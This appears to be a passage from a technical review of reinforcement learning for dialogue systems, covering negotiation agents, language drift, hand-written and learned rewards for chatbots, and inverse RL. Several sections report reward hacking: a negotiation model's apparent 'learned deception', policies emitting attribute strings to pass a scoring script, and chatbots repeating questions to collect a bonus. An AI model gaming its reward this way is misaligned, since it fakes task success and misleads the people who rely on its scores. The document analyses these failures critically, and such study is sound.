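The hand-written policy beat every learned policy in both success rate and reward on all 12 tasks in the two larger domains. Learned policies earned more reward on three of the six Cambridge tasks, all with recognition errors. The hand-written policy's wins are more striking because it had the handicap Paek had complained about. However, the hand-written rules and the simulated user came from the same Cambridge group, so the rules may have suited this user unusually well, and nobody tested the policies on people.

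GP-SARSA's lead over the deep methods was largest with little data. After 1,000 dialogues, it succeeded 76 percent of the time and DQN 58 percent. After 10,000, the two were nearly level (80 and 79 percent), and DQN earned slightly more reward. GP-SARSA adapted badly to conditions it had not seen. Its Cambridge policy earned 13.5 points when trained and tested without errors, but 0.6 when tested with 15 percent errors. The eNAC policy, also trained without errors, earned 9.7 in the same test.

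### Learning to negotiate in words

These policies all chose among dialogue acts, which developers have to define for each new task. A negotiation is hard to reduce to a list of acts, but its outcome is easy to score. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to negotiate directly in English.

In one negotiation game, two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must divide them. Each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. If they report the same division at the end, each scores the value of what they got. If their reports differ or they give up, both score zero. Researchers at Facebook paid people to play 5,808 games and trained a sequence-to-sequence model on the conversations. Given one player's values, the model learned to predict every word of each conversation and then the final division.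 It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

They then improved it in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning through self-play, in which one copy of the model negotiated with another and learned from the scores. Each word the learner wrote received a share of the credit:

0.95ᵏ × (final score − average score)

where k is the number of words between that word and the end of the dialogue. If the learner scores 8 when the average is 5, its last word gets 3 points of credit, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.1. A decisive offer and the word "the" next to it get almost the same credit, which is one reason why learning over words is slow.

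The second method, called rollouts, needs no further training. Before each turn, the model generates 10 candidate messages and simulates five continuations of the game for each. It sends the message with the highest average score. The table gives the model's average score, then its opponent's, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals with people |
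|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Self-play raised the average score by almost two points against the imitation model but lowered it against people, with or without rollouts. Only rollouts without self-play raised the average against people. Lewis and colleagues say that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation in negotiations with humans, but this is true only of games that ended in a deal (6.4 points, or 8.0 with rollouts, compared with 6.2 for imitation). The models trained with reinforcement learning tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model usually gave in, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

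Lewis and colleagues also found cases where a model asked for items worth nothing to it and later conceded them as a "compromise". They call this learned deception. It worked in their example, but a transcript cannot show whether the model planned the concession or just made a greedy first demand.

### Language drift and the "shutdown"

The score in this game depends only on the final division. If "I want the three balls" and "balls balls balls" both persuade the partner to hand over three balls, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the English sentence. When both copies learn at once, each can also adapt to the other's odd usage, and the pair may settle on a code that works only between them, a problem known as language drift.

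When Lewis and colleagues updated both copies, the messages drifted away from human English. To limit this, they kept the partner fixed as the imitation model, so that messages had to work on a model of human English, and made one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Perplexity on people's messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that this rise may reflect different bargaining as well as worse English. Later systems often used a KL penalty to limit the drift.

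In July 2017, newspapers reported the drift as dangerous. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" (Fortune, 2026). Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted programs that could talk to people, so it had stopped the experiments in which the models drifted and changed the training to keep them to English. Lewis's co-author Dhruv Batra said there had been no reward for sticking to English, and gave the example of repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The team's paper had already described both precautions in June.

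### Latent actions

Drift can occur because reinforcement learning over words changes the same weights that produce grammatical sentences. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, separated the two. Their model first picks a latent action z, a code with no predefined meaning, and then writes a reply x from it:

p(x | c) = p(x | z) · p(z | c)

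where c is the conversation so far. The code consists of 10 symbols with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10¹³ combinations. Both parts learn from human dialogues. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the choice of z and leaves the part that writes the sentence alone. The policy also makes one decision per turn instead of one per word, so a dialogue with 10 replies of 10 words involves 10 decisions instead of 100.

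Zhao and colleagues tested this on the item-division game and on MultiWoz, a collection of recorded conversations about services such as trains. BLEU measures how closely a reply's wording matches that of the human reply. Each cell shows the values before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and type of action | Task result | Perplexity | Language measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, words | 3.75 → 7.61 points | 5.23 → 8.23 | 109 → 5 different replies |
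| Negotiation, latent | 2.65 → 7.27 points | 5.35 → 6.14 | 58 → 202 different replies |
| MultiWoz, words | 61.0 → 79.1% success | 3.98 → 17.11 | BLEU 18.9 → 1.4 |
| MultiWoz, latent | 57.4 → 79.2% success | 4.05 → 5.22 | BLEU 19.1 → 12.8 |

Latent actions hardly changed the task results, but they preserved much more of the language. In the negotiation game, the word-level policy had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in, and it played every test game with just five different messages. Its training followed the same schedule of one supervised update for every four reinforcement learning updates, so mixing in supervised updates does not stop a policy from exploiting its partner.

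On MultiWoz, the word-level policy produced strings of train numbers, places and days instead of sentences. A script scored the dialogues by checking whether the replies contained what the user had asked for, and these strings passed this check. Reciting every attribute had been only a theoretical risk with the hand-written success measures, but here it was documented. Adding occasional supervised updates improved the language but limited the task score.

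The separation is only a partial safeguard. The latent policy's BLEU score still fell by a third, although this may be partly because its replies gave more information. When Zhao and colleagues used continuous numbers instead of symbols for z, training was unstable and often broke down. They suspect that exploration reached codes unlike any in the supervised training, which the sentence writer had never learned to turn into sentences. They also did not test the policies with people. On MultiWoz, the user's next line came from the recording regardless of what the system had just said, so a success rate close to the human 82.3 percent does not mean that the policy could hold such a conversation.

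## Writing rewards by hand for chit-chat

Chit-chat has no task, such as a booking, whose completion can be checked, and the first neural chatbots learned without rewards, by predicting the next line of a conversation. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a seq2seq model on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. It answered correctly that a cat has a tail, but it said it was a lawyer in reply to one question about its job and a doctor in reply to the next. When a user asked what it liked to talk about, it answered "nothing". Vinyals and Le wrote that the model optimised "the wrong objective function", because people talk to exchange information over a whole conversation and the model only predicts one step ahead.

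### Why the likeliest reply is dull

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the replies that such a model ranked highest. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word. "Twenty-five" ranked much lower, at −1.64. Yet only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contained "I don't know".

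Suppose 10 percent of people answer the question with "I don't know" and the other 90 percent give ages spread evenly over 60 values. Each age then has a probability of 1.5 percent, so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply. A model can learn these probabilities perfectly and still be dull, because it outputs the most likely reply.

Wei, Lu and colleagues tested this explanation on an English–German translation system in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (2017). Its output was normally 99 percent as long as human translations. They shuffled the training pairs so that an English sentence no longer determined the German one. The output shrank to 93 percent of the human length when they shuffled three quarters of the pairs, and to 74 percent when they shuffled all of them. The words also became more common and less varied. This supports the explanation,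 but the chatbot they trained for comparison produced replies only 81 percent as long as human ones, a larger drop than in the translation system with three quarters of its pairs shuffled. The chatbot's training set was also far smaller (221,000 examples, compared with 5.8 million), which may account for part of the difference.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, reached a similar conclusion by analysing the training objective. If a message has K different replies in the data, each reply can get a probability roughly proportional to 1/K, while words that several replies share gain probability from all of them. Replies made of common words therefore get a high probability whatever the message.

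Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply with the highest value of

(1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply)

where λ sets the balance between the terms. The second term measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. "Twenty-five" suggests a question about age, while "I don't know" could follow almost anything. This criterion, based on mutual information, raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to all words in replies to Twitter messages from 0.107 to 0.270. A version that instead subtracted λ log p(reply) had a loophole. It penalised fluent English along with dull English, and the model tended to pick ungrammatical replies. The researchers fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words.

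### Why chatbots loop

Two copies of the mutual-information chatbot could still get stuck in a loop. In a conversation from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), one copy says "See you later" and the two then repeat it to each other indefinitely. Loops are inevitable if a model receives only the last two turns and always picks its top reply, because whenever the same two turns recur, the same replies follow.

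Repetition within a text also makes further repetition more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues gave a language model a sentence followed by copies of it. Over 90 percent of the words were more probable in the first copy than in the original sentence, and further copies raised the probabilities again. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that when a model always chose the most likely next word, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Repetition in the training data may be part of the cause. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with repetition in a model's output.

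### Three rewards for a reply

The 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make chatbots consider where a conversation was going. They wrote three formulas for a good reply a, given the partner's last turn q and the speaker's own previous turn p:

ease of answering: r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

information flow: r₂ = −log cos(h_p, h_a)

semantic coherence: r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | p, q) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

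The sum in r₁ runs over eight dull responses s, such as "I have no idea", and each N is a number of words. The reward is high if the reply is unlikely to provoke any of the eight. In r₂, h_p and h_a are lists of numbers that represent the speaker's last two turns, and their cosine is close to 1 when the turns are similar. (As printed, the formula has no value for a cosine of zero or below.) r₃ is the mutual-information idea again, with p_back coming from a model trained to predict messages from replies. All these probabilities come from fixed seq2seq models, not from the policy under training. The total reward is

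r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Training had three stages:

1. Train a seq2seq model on about 80 million pairs from film subtitles.
2. Use reinforcement learning to raise the mutual-information score of its replies. A policy that starts out dull would explore mostly dull conversations, so Li and colleagues wanted a livelier starting point.
3. Let two copies of the resulting model talk to each other, and train on the total reward r.

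In the second stage, each update follows

∇ log p(a | p, q) · [m(a) − b]

where m(a) is the reply's score and b is another network's estimate of the score to expect. A reply that beats the estimate becomes more probable. At first the algorithm applied this only to the end of each reply and trained the opening words by ordinary likelihood. It gradually shortened the likelihood part to nothing.

The third stage also began with an easier version of the problem, conversations of two turns, and worked up to five. The model considered five candidate replies at every turn, which already allows 3,125 different five-turn conversations. The update was

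∇J ≈ Σ ∇ log p(aᵢ | pᵢ, qᵢ) · Σ r(aᵢ)

Each sum runs over the whole conversation, so every reply gets credit for the total. A reply can therefore earn reward for what it leads to, but also for good turns it did nothing to cause.

### Longer conversations, similar replies

The first comparison used simulated conversations and automatic measures. Diversity is the number of distinct words, or pairs of adjacent words, divided by the total number of words.

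| Measure | Seq2seq | Mutual information | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in turns | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Diversity, single words | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Diversity, word pairs | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

Human judges then compared the reinforcement learning model with the mutual-information model. Three judges assessed each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations.

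| Question | Reinforcement learning better | Worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which five-turn conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The general quality of single replies did not improve significantly, which Li and colleagues expected because they had trained the model for long-term reward. The strongest result is the judges' preference for the model's whole conversations, but the model held these with a copy of itself. Nobody in the study chatted with it, so the result has the same weakness as any test of a policy with only its own simulated user.

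The length measure is weaker evidence. A conversation counted as over when either copy gave one of eight listed dull responses, or when two successive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80 percent of their words. The reward discouraged almost exactly these two things, so the trained model had a built-in advantage on this measure.

### Ways to earn the reward without good conversation

The table lists ways a dialogue system can score well on each formula while talking badly. Entries marked "Observed" describe behaviour that Li and colleagues saw in their trained model. The other entries come from analysis.

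| Reward | What would raise it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | Provoking dull answers that are not on the list, such as "no clue" | Analysis |
| Ease of answering | Ending replies with a question | Observed as a tendency |
| Information flow | Changing the subject | Observed in some conversations |
| Information flow | Rotating through a few different lines | Observed |
| Semantic coherence | Handing the partner's own words back | Analysis |

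Li and colleagues argued that the short list would also cover paraphrases, because the model represents similar dull responses in similar ways. That is plausible for typical replies, but a learning algorithm searches for dull replies that the list doesn't cover. The formula also penalises a dull reply only if it makes another dull reply likely. Both sample conversations they printed for the trained model eventually reach "I don't know what you are talking about".

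The clearest failure is the rotation in one conversation, where the copies cycle through "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." Because two speakers are alternating over three lines, neither repeats their own previous line, so r₂ stays high. The length measure would fail to detect the loop for the same reason. Li and colleagues blamed the short conversational history that the model takes into account.

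The coherence reward, r₃, should discourage changes of subject, but with these weights a change can still raise the total reward. If a new topic lowers the cosine from 0.9 to 0.1, r₂ rises by 2.2, which adds 0.55 to the total. The total therefore rises unless r₃ falls by more than 1.1. For comparison, the per-word scores of "I don't know" and "Twenty-five" in the 2015 ranking differed by only 0.85. Li and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off between relevance and repetition. They concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that the reward should ideally come from people.

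### Learning at the level of whole utterances

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, wrote five more rewards and let people chat with the results. Their starting model had learned from 109,000 Reddit conversations. It practised with a fixed copy of itself, for only three turns each, because longer conversations tended to go off topic. The rewards were:

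- **Sentiment:** a higher score for replies that a separate network associated with positive emojis.
- **Questions:** a bonus if the reply contained both a question word and a question mark.
- **Repetition:** a penalty for reusing words from the model's earlier turns, not counting question words and very common words.
- **Similarity:** a higher score for replies close in meaning to the user's message.
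- **Toxicity:** a penalty equal to the probability of toxicity, according to a classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments.

Word-level learning has to spread such rewards over individual choices from a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Whether a reply repeats an earlier one is a property of the reply as a whole, so this gives little guidance about any single word. The model used by Saleh and colleagues first draws a list of 600 numbers, z, that represents the coming utterance, and then writes the words from it. Their method, VHRL, treats z as an action too and minimises

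−[α R log p(z | s) + β R log p(words | z, s)]

where s is the conversation so far, R is the future reward, and α and β weight the two levels. The latent actions of Zhao and colleagues also gave the policy one decision per turn, but they froze the part that writes the sentence. VHRL trains both parts.

A hundred paid online workers rated the chatbots for quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to what the user had said. The table gives the sum of the four ratings, from 4 to 28. The last row comes from a separate study.

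| Reward used in training | Word level only | VHRL |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| Repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 |
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 |
| All five combined | 13.84 | 14.49 |

The lowest rating went to a policy that exploited its reward. With word-level learning and the question bonus, the model quickly learned to ask one question over and over. It earned more reward than VHRL did, but its diversity rating was only 2.45 out of 7. Saleh and colleagues had included chat length as a sign of engagement, yet this model had the longest chats in either study, at 13.0 on average. A reward based on chat length would have favored it over all the other models.

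The mismatch between reward and human ratings was milder for similarity. VHRL raised the similarity score more than word-level learning did, yet people rated its output lower. For repetition, the method that earned more reward also got better ratings.

The toxicity reward reduced swearing from 1.5 percent of replies to less than a third of that. But harmless replies could still ignore the user. When a user called the trained chatbot an idiot, it answered "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me".

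Saleh and colleagues combined the rewards to make them harder to exploit, with weights of 0.5 for repetition, 0.25 for questions, 0.15 for sentiment and 0.05 each for similarity and toxicity. The penalty for repeating a question then usually exceeds the reward for asking it. Some loopholes probably remain. For example, the model could ask "How are you?" every turn and receive the question reward without a repetition penalty, because the phrase consists of a question word and two very common words.

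With the combined reward, VHRL scored 14.49, compared with 14.27 for the starting model, which had no reinforcement learning. This is a very small gain, and the published ratings have no margins of error. Word-level learning made the model slightly worse. The case for VHRL is therefore that it made the chatbot politer and more positive without making conversations worse, although its average quality rating was only 2.91 out of 7.

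### Patching the formulas

Simple features can produce bad replies even without any learning. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) raised the probability of chosen kinds of words while a chatbot was writing. Favouring question words too strongly produced "What???????", which would also have earned the question bonus of Saleh and colleagues. Favouring words related to the user's message produced a list of drinks in answer to a question about coffee. Moderate settings worked much better, and See and colleagues concluded that good conversation requires balance, for example between asking questions and answering them. A reward that rises with every question keeps favouring more questions, even past that balance.

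Designers can add exceptions to hand-written rewards, as they once did to flowcharts. *Refine and Imitate* (2020), which describes a chatbot trained to persuade people, gives a reward of −2 for repetitive or inconsistent replies. But a speaker sometimes has good reason to repeat a question, so the system penalizes a repeated question only if the user has already answered it.

Replacing the formulas with a language model's judgement has not removed the problem. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), dialogue models trained on scores from a small language model learned to write overlong replies, ask unnecessary clarifying questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but adding a reward based on length led to new ones. A much stronger judge was harder to exploit, but the researchers did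 not use it for training because of its cost and usage limits.

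## Learning the reward from human conversations

After their 2016 experiment with hand-written rewards, Li and colleagues concluded that the reward should ideally come from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way to do this without ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward. IRL works in the other direction, using the replies people chose in recorded conversations to look for a reward that would make those replies the best choices, or nearly so.

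### Working backwards from behaviour

In its simplest form, IRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The designer chooses the features φ, such as the number of wrong values, and the algorithm looks for the weights w. Adding up the features over a dialogue, and averaging over all the dialogues that a policy π produces, gives the policy's feature expectations:

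μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The policy's expected return is then w · μ(π). An expert's behaviour is optimal if w · μ(expert) is at least w · μ(π) for every other policy π.

Suppose a human operator has the job from the day-and-month example and always asks two narrow questions. With the better recogniser, the feature expectations of the three strategies are:

| Strategy | Interactions | Wrong values | Empty slots |
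|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ask one open question, then close | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ask two narrow questions, then close | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The weights here are costs, so the operator's strategy must have the lowest total. This gives two conditions:

3w_i + 0.2w_e ≤ 2w_i + 0.6w_e, or w_e ≥ 2.5w_i

3w_i + 0.2w_e ≤ w_i + 2w_f, or w_f ≥ w_i + 0.1w_e

The original costs (w_i = 1, w_e = 5, w_f = 5) meet both conditions, but so do costs of 1, 3 and 2, and costs of zero. When every cost is zero, all strategies are equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Infinitely many rewards fit the observations, so the problem is underdetermined.

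This matters when conditions change. Suppose the recogniser gets worse, with error rates of 0.6 after a narrow question and 0.9 after the open one. Under the original costs, asking two narrow questions is still best, at 9 compared with 11 for either alternative. Under costs of 1, 3 and 2, asking two narrow questions comes to 6.6 and closing at once comes to only 5, so the system closes at once. The operator's behaviour with the good recogniser cannot show which reward is right.

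IRL algorithms therefore need a further rule for choosing among rewards. One rule picks the weights that make the expert beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Another, maximum entropy IRL, assumes that people choose imperfectly and that the probability of a dialogue is proportional to e raised to the power of its return. A dialogue with a return 2 points higher is then about 7.4 times as likely. A reward of zero would make all dialogues equally likely, which fits the recordings badly unless people chose at random. Some ambiguity still remains. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the return of all dialogues with the same starting point by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the recordings whether the true reward includes it.

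### Learning from wizards and callers

Paek and Pieraccini suggested using IRL on conversations between people, so that a dialogue system could learn to behave like a human operator. Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs*, applied the idea to dialogues from a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014), in *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare*, extended the approach to the rest of the model, learning the users' possible intentions and a model of their behaviour, as well as the reward, from healthcare dialogues.

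Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) say in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* that the linear programming method of Boularias and colleagues does not scale well to real applications. An IRL algorithm typically has to find good policies for many candidate rewards, and finding a good policy for even one reward was already hard in a POMDP.

Wizards usually hear the user clearly, so their choices provide little evidence about how much a confirmation is worth when recognition is poor. They can also make poor choices. A reward inferred from Rieser and Lemon's wizards, for example, would probably favour overlong lists of songs. One proposed remedy is to have an expert score the recorded dialogues afterwards and fit the reward to the scores, which is closer to regression on satisfaction ratings.

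The expert can also be the caller. In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) treated the user as a decision-maker whose actions are replies. Their algorithm infers from recorded behaviour a reward that the user seems to be pursuing, and the simulated user then chooses replies that earn this reward. They observed that existing simulators mostly aimed to reproduce the statistics of a collection of recordings.

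In principle, such a user can adapt when the dialogue system changes its strategy, while a bigram user keeps the reply frequencies of the old recordings. Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, lists this mutual adaptation of person and machine among the uses of IRL. *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* uses the method to infer a separate simulated user for each kind of behaviour found in one collection, instead of a single average caller.

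But the reward for a simulated user is underdetermined too. If no recorded caller was ever asked for four facts at once, some of the rewards that fit the recordings will make the simulated user answer such a question, and others will make it hang up. Callers may also not pursue goals consistently, especially when they are confused about what the system can do.

### A classifier as the reward

Another approach is to train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell human replies from the chatbot's, and use its output as the reward. No designer has to choose the features. Suppose that people give a certain reply to a message with probability p_human, and the chatbot gives it with probability p_model. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and machine replies, its training raises

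p_human · log D + p_model · log(1 − D)

where D is the probability it assigns to the reply being human. This is highest when p_human/D = p_model/(1 − D), which gives

D = p_human / (p_human + p_model)

A reply with a human probability of 0.02 and a model probability of 0.08 therefore scores 0.2. If the model probability were 0.005, the reply would score 0.8. The reward is high for replies the chatbot uses too rarely and low for those it uses too often, so nobody has to draw up a list of dull responses. In the earlier example where 10 percent of people answered "I don't know" when asked their age, a chatbot that always gave this answer would score 0.1/1.1, or 0.09.

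However, this reward is valid only for the chatbot that the discriminator was trained on. If the discriminator stays fixed while the policy learns, the policy gets the highest reward by always giving the reply that scores 0.8. The correct score for that reply then falls to 0.02/1.02, or about 0.02, so the discriminator has to keep learning alongside the policy. If the chatbot ever matched people exactly, every reply would score 0.5 and the reward would no longer favour any of them.

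This arrangement is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which had already worked well for images. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's error, because a small change to a pixel causes a small change in the score. A word can't be changed slightly in this way, so researchers used policy gradients instead.

### Training a chatbot to pass as human

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, applied this to chit-chat. They began with a seq2seq model trained on film subtitles, and a discriminator trained to separate real replies from that model's replies. The two then took turns:

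1. Update the discriminator five times, using real replies as human examples and the chatbot's new replies to the same messages as machine examples.
2. Have the chatbot reply to a message, score the reply with the discriminator, and update the chatbot using that score.
3. Update the chatbot on the real reply to the message, then return to step 1.

The update in step 2 has the same form as in the 2016 experiment, but the score is now the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the reply, given the last two turns. Every word in a reply gets the same credit because the whole reply gets one score. If the chatbot answers "I don't know" when asked its name, all three words get a low score, although "I" would be a good start for "I am John". Li and colleagues therefore scored partial replies as well. After each word, the chatbot completed the reply five times at random, and the word's reward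 was the discriminator's average score for those completions. A reply of 20 words needs 100 completions, so they spread the work over eight graphics processors. They also tried training the discriminator to score unfinished replies directly. This was much faster but made the discriminator less accurate, and the completions gave better results.

Step 3 is called teacher forcing. Without it, training failed, and the chatbot's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours. Li and colleagues explain that if the chatbot temporarily gets worse, the discriminator soon recognises nearly all its replies as machine-generated. Every reply then scores badly, so the chatbot gets no information about what a good reply would look like, and it is very unlikely to find one by chance. Updating on a real reply is the same as ordinary likelihood training, so the method alternates between imitation and reinforcement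 learning.

The researchers still needed hand-written fixes alongside the learned reward. They removed very short replies from the training data, gave less weight to replies made of common words, and penalised words the chatbot had already used. They also applied such measures to the ordinary seq2seq models, so these do not explain the differences between the models.

### Results with a trained judge and with people

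The first evaluation used a different classifier from the one used in training. "Adversarial success" is the share of cases this evaluator misclassifies, so 50 percent would mean that it cannot distinguish the chatbot from people. As a check, Li and colleagues also measured how often an evaluator could distinguish a chatbot's replies from randomly chosen human replies. A low figure suggests that the chatbot is succeeding by being random.

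| Model | Adversarial success (%) | Distinguished from random replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq, most likely word each time | 4.9 | 94.5 |
| Mutual information | 7.3 | 95.3 |
| Adversarial, one score per reply | 8.0 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial, partial replies scored | 9.8 | 95.2 |
| Seq2seq, words drawn at random from its probabilities | 37.2 | 67.9 |

Even the better adversarial model escaped detection in fewer than one case in ten. The ordinary seq2seq model scored by far the highest when it drew its words at random, though one of its replies, to a remark about a medical test, began "objects pick objects up objects objects". The evaluator's score was therefore a poor measure of conversation quality, which is why the researchers had added the second column.

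Human evaluation gave a more favourable result. Three judges compared the adversarial model with the mutual-information model on each of 200 items. They preferred the adversarial model's single replies in 62 percent of cases and the mutual-information model's in 18 percent. For three-turn conversations between two chatbots, the figures were 72 and 10 percent. The hand-written rewards of 2016 had clearly improved whole conversations but not single replies.

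Li and colleagues conclude that the discriminator is a more general and effective reward. The gain in single replies is large enough to support this. However, the two models came from separate experiments with different training details, and no judges compared them directly. Again, nobody chatted with the system. The same method brought no clear improvement in early tests on machine translation, and the researchers suspect that it helps mainly where many replies are acceptable.

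### Scoring each move in a task dialogue

The standard reward for a booking requires knowing the user's goal. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* replaces it with a reward learned from the MultiWoz conversations. Takanobu and colleagues used 10,483 of these dialogues, in which one person played the user and another the system. Their policy chooses dialogue acts, and a network called the reward estimator gives every combination of state and action a score f(s, a). The estimator's training raises

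E_human[ f(s, a) ] − E_policy[ f(s, a) ]

In other words, it learns to give high scores to what the human operators did and low scores to what the policy does. Training repeats four steps. The program samples human dialogues, runs the policy with a simulated user, updates the estimator with both sets, and then updates the policy with the reward

r = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The second term is a bonus for less likely actions. It is 0.7 for an action with probability 0.5 and 3.0 for one with probability 0.05. This bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action where people use several.

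The method is a form of maximum entropy IRL and is closely related to the discriminator. Earlier work used a discriminator of the form p/(p + π), where p is a learned estimate of how people behave and π is the policy's known probability for the action. Takanobu and colleagues trained f directly instead because they expected this to be more stable. They also split f into a basic reward and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s). The network learns the potential h, which a designer would otherwise have to write.

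Guided Dialog Policy Learning compares its method with three others trained on a hand-written reward of 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. One of the three is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Guided Dialog Policy Learning uses the same algorithm, so only the reward differs. The comparison also includes ALDM, which learns its reward by training a discriminator to judge whole dialogues. All the methods began with some imitation of the human dialogues. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall for the facts the user requested, and a dialogue counts as successful if the system supplies all of them and makes the right bookings.

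| Method | Reward | Turns | Requested facts (F1, %) | Bookings matched (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MBCM (Gaussian processes) | Hand-written | 3.0 | 19.0 | 44.3 | 28.9 |
| ACER (actor-critic) | Hand-written | 10.5 | 78.0 | 62.8 | 50.8 |
| PPO | Hand-written | 9.8 | 83.3 | 69.1 | 59.1 |
| ALDM | Learned, paid at the end | 12.5 | 81.2 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Guided, paid at the end | Learned | 7.5 | 88.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
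| Guided, paid every turn | Learned | 7.6 | 95.0 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Human operators | – | 7.4 | 66.9 | 95.3 | 75.0 |

Changing only the reward raised PPO's success rate from 59.1 to 86.5 percent. Roughly a third of the gain disappeared when the reward came only at the end of the dialogue, so feedback at every turn explains only part of the improvement. A version with the older discriminator form reached 80.5 percent.

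The Gaussian-process policy packed many dialogue acts into each turn to avoid the turn penalty, which made its dialogues short and mostly unsuccessful. Takanobu and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written reward, but PPO and ACER had the same reward and took about ten turns per dialogue, so the learning method must also have contributed.

This policy had a higher success rate than the human operators even though it was trained to resemble people, but the comparison is misleading. The people playing users in MultiWoz probably forgot to ask for some of the facts in their instructions, which a simulated user does not do, and those dialogues count as failures. The human operators were clearly better at making bookings.

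The learned reward tracked success, although the estimator had never received a success label. Among 1,000 simulated dialogues, the 865 successful ones had an average return of 11.2, and the other 135 averaged −71.6. This is the study's best evidence that a system can learn what a task requires from human behaviour alone.

The main weakness is a common one: training and testing used the same agenda-based simulated user. With a neural simulated user instead, the guided policy's success rate was only 19.7 percent, and PPO's was 18.3 percent. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the drop to the neural user's often unreasonable replies. Their explanation is plausible because every method did badly, but the results give little evidence that the guided policy's advantage extends to other users.

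Human evaluation left this question open because the judges only read conversations with the simulated user and never used the system themselves. Paid online workers read pairs of these dialogues, which templates had turned into sentences, and chose the better one. Each comparison covered 100 user goals, with three workers per pair. On task success, the guided policy beat PPO 59 to 10 (with 31 ties), ACER 52 to 18, and ALDM 61 to 15. The workers mostly agreed with the automatic measures.

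### Looking human and being useful

A discriminator measures how closely a reply resembles those of the recorded speakers, which is only an indirect sign of how good the reply is. In task dialogues, replies that resemble the recordings tend to be helpful, because the recorded operators were trying to help. This is much less true of film subtitles, where characters lie, insult each other and change the subject. If a quarter of film characters answer a request for help with a joke, a chatbot that never jokes can raise its score by answering some requests with jokes.

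The measure also discourages a chatbot from giving better answers than people do. Suppose a chatbot finds an unusually clear answer that people give with probability 0.001, and uses it with probability 0.05. The ideal discriminator gives the answer a score of 0.02, because people use it much less often than the chatbot does. A satisfaction rating could favour the same answer.

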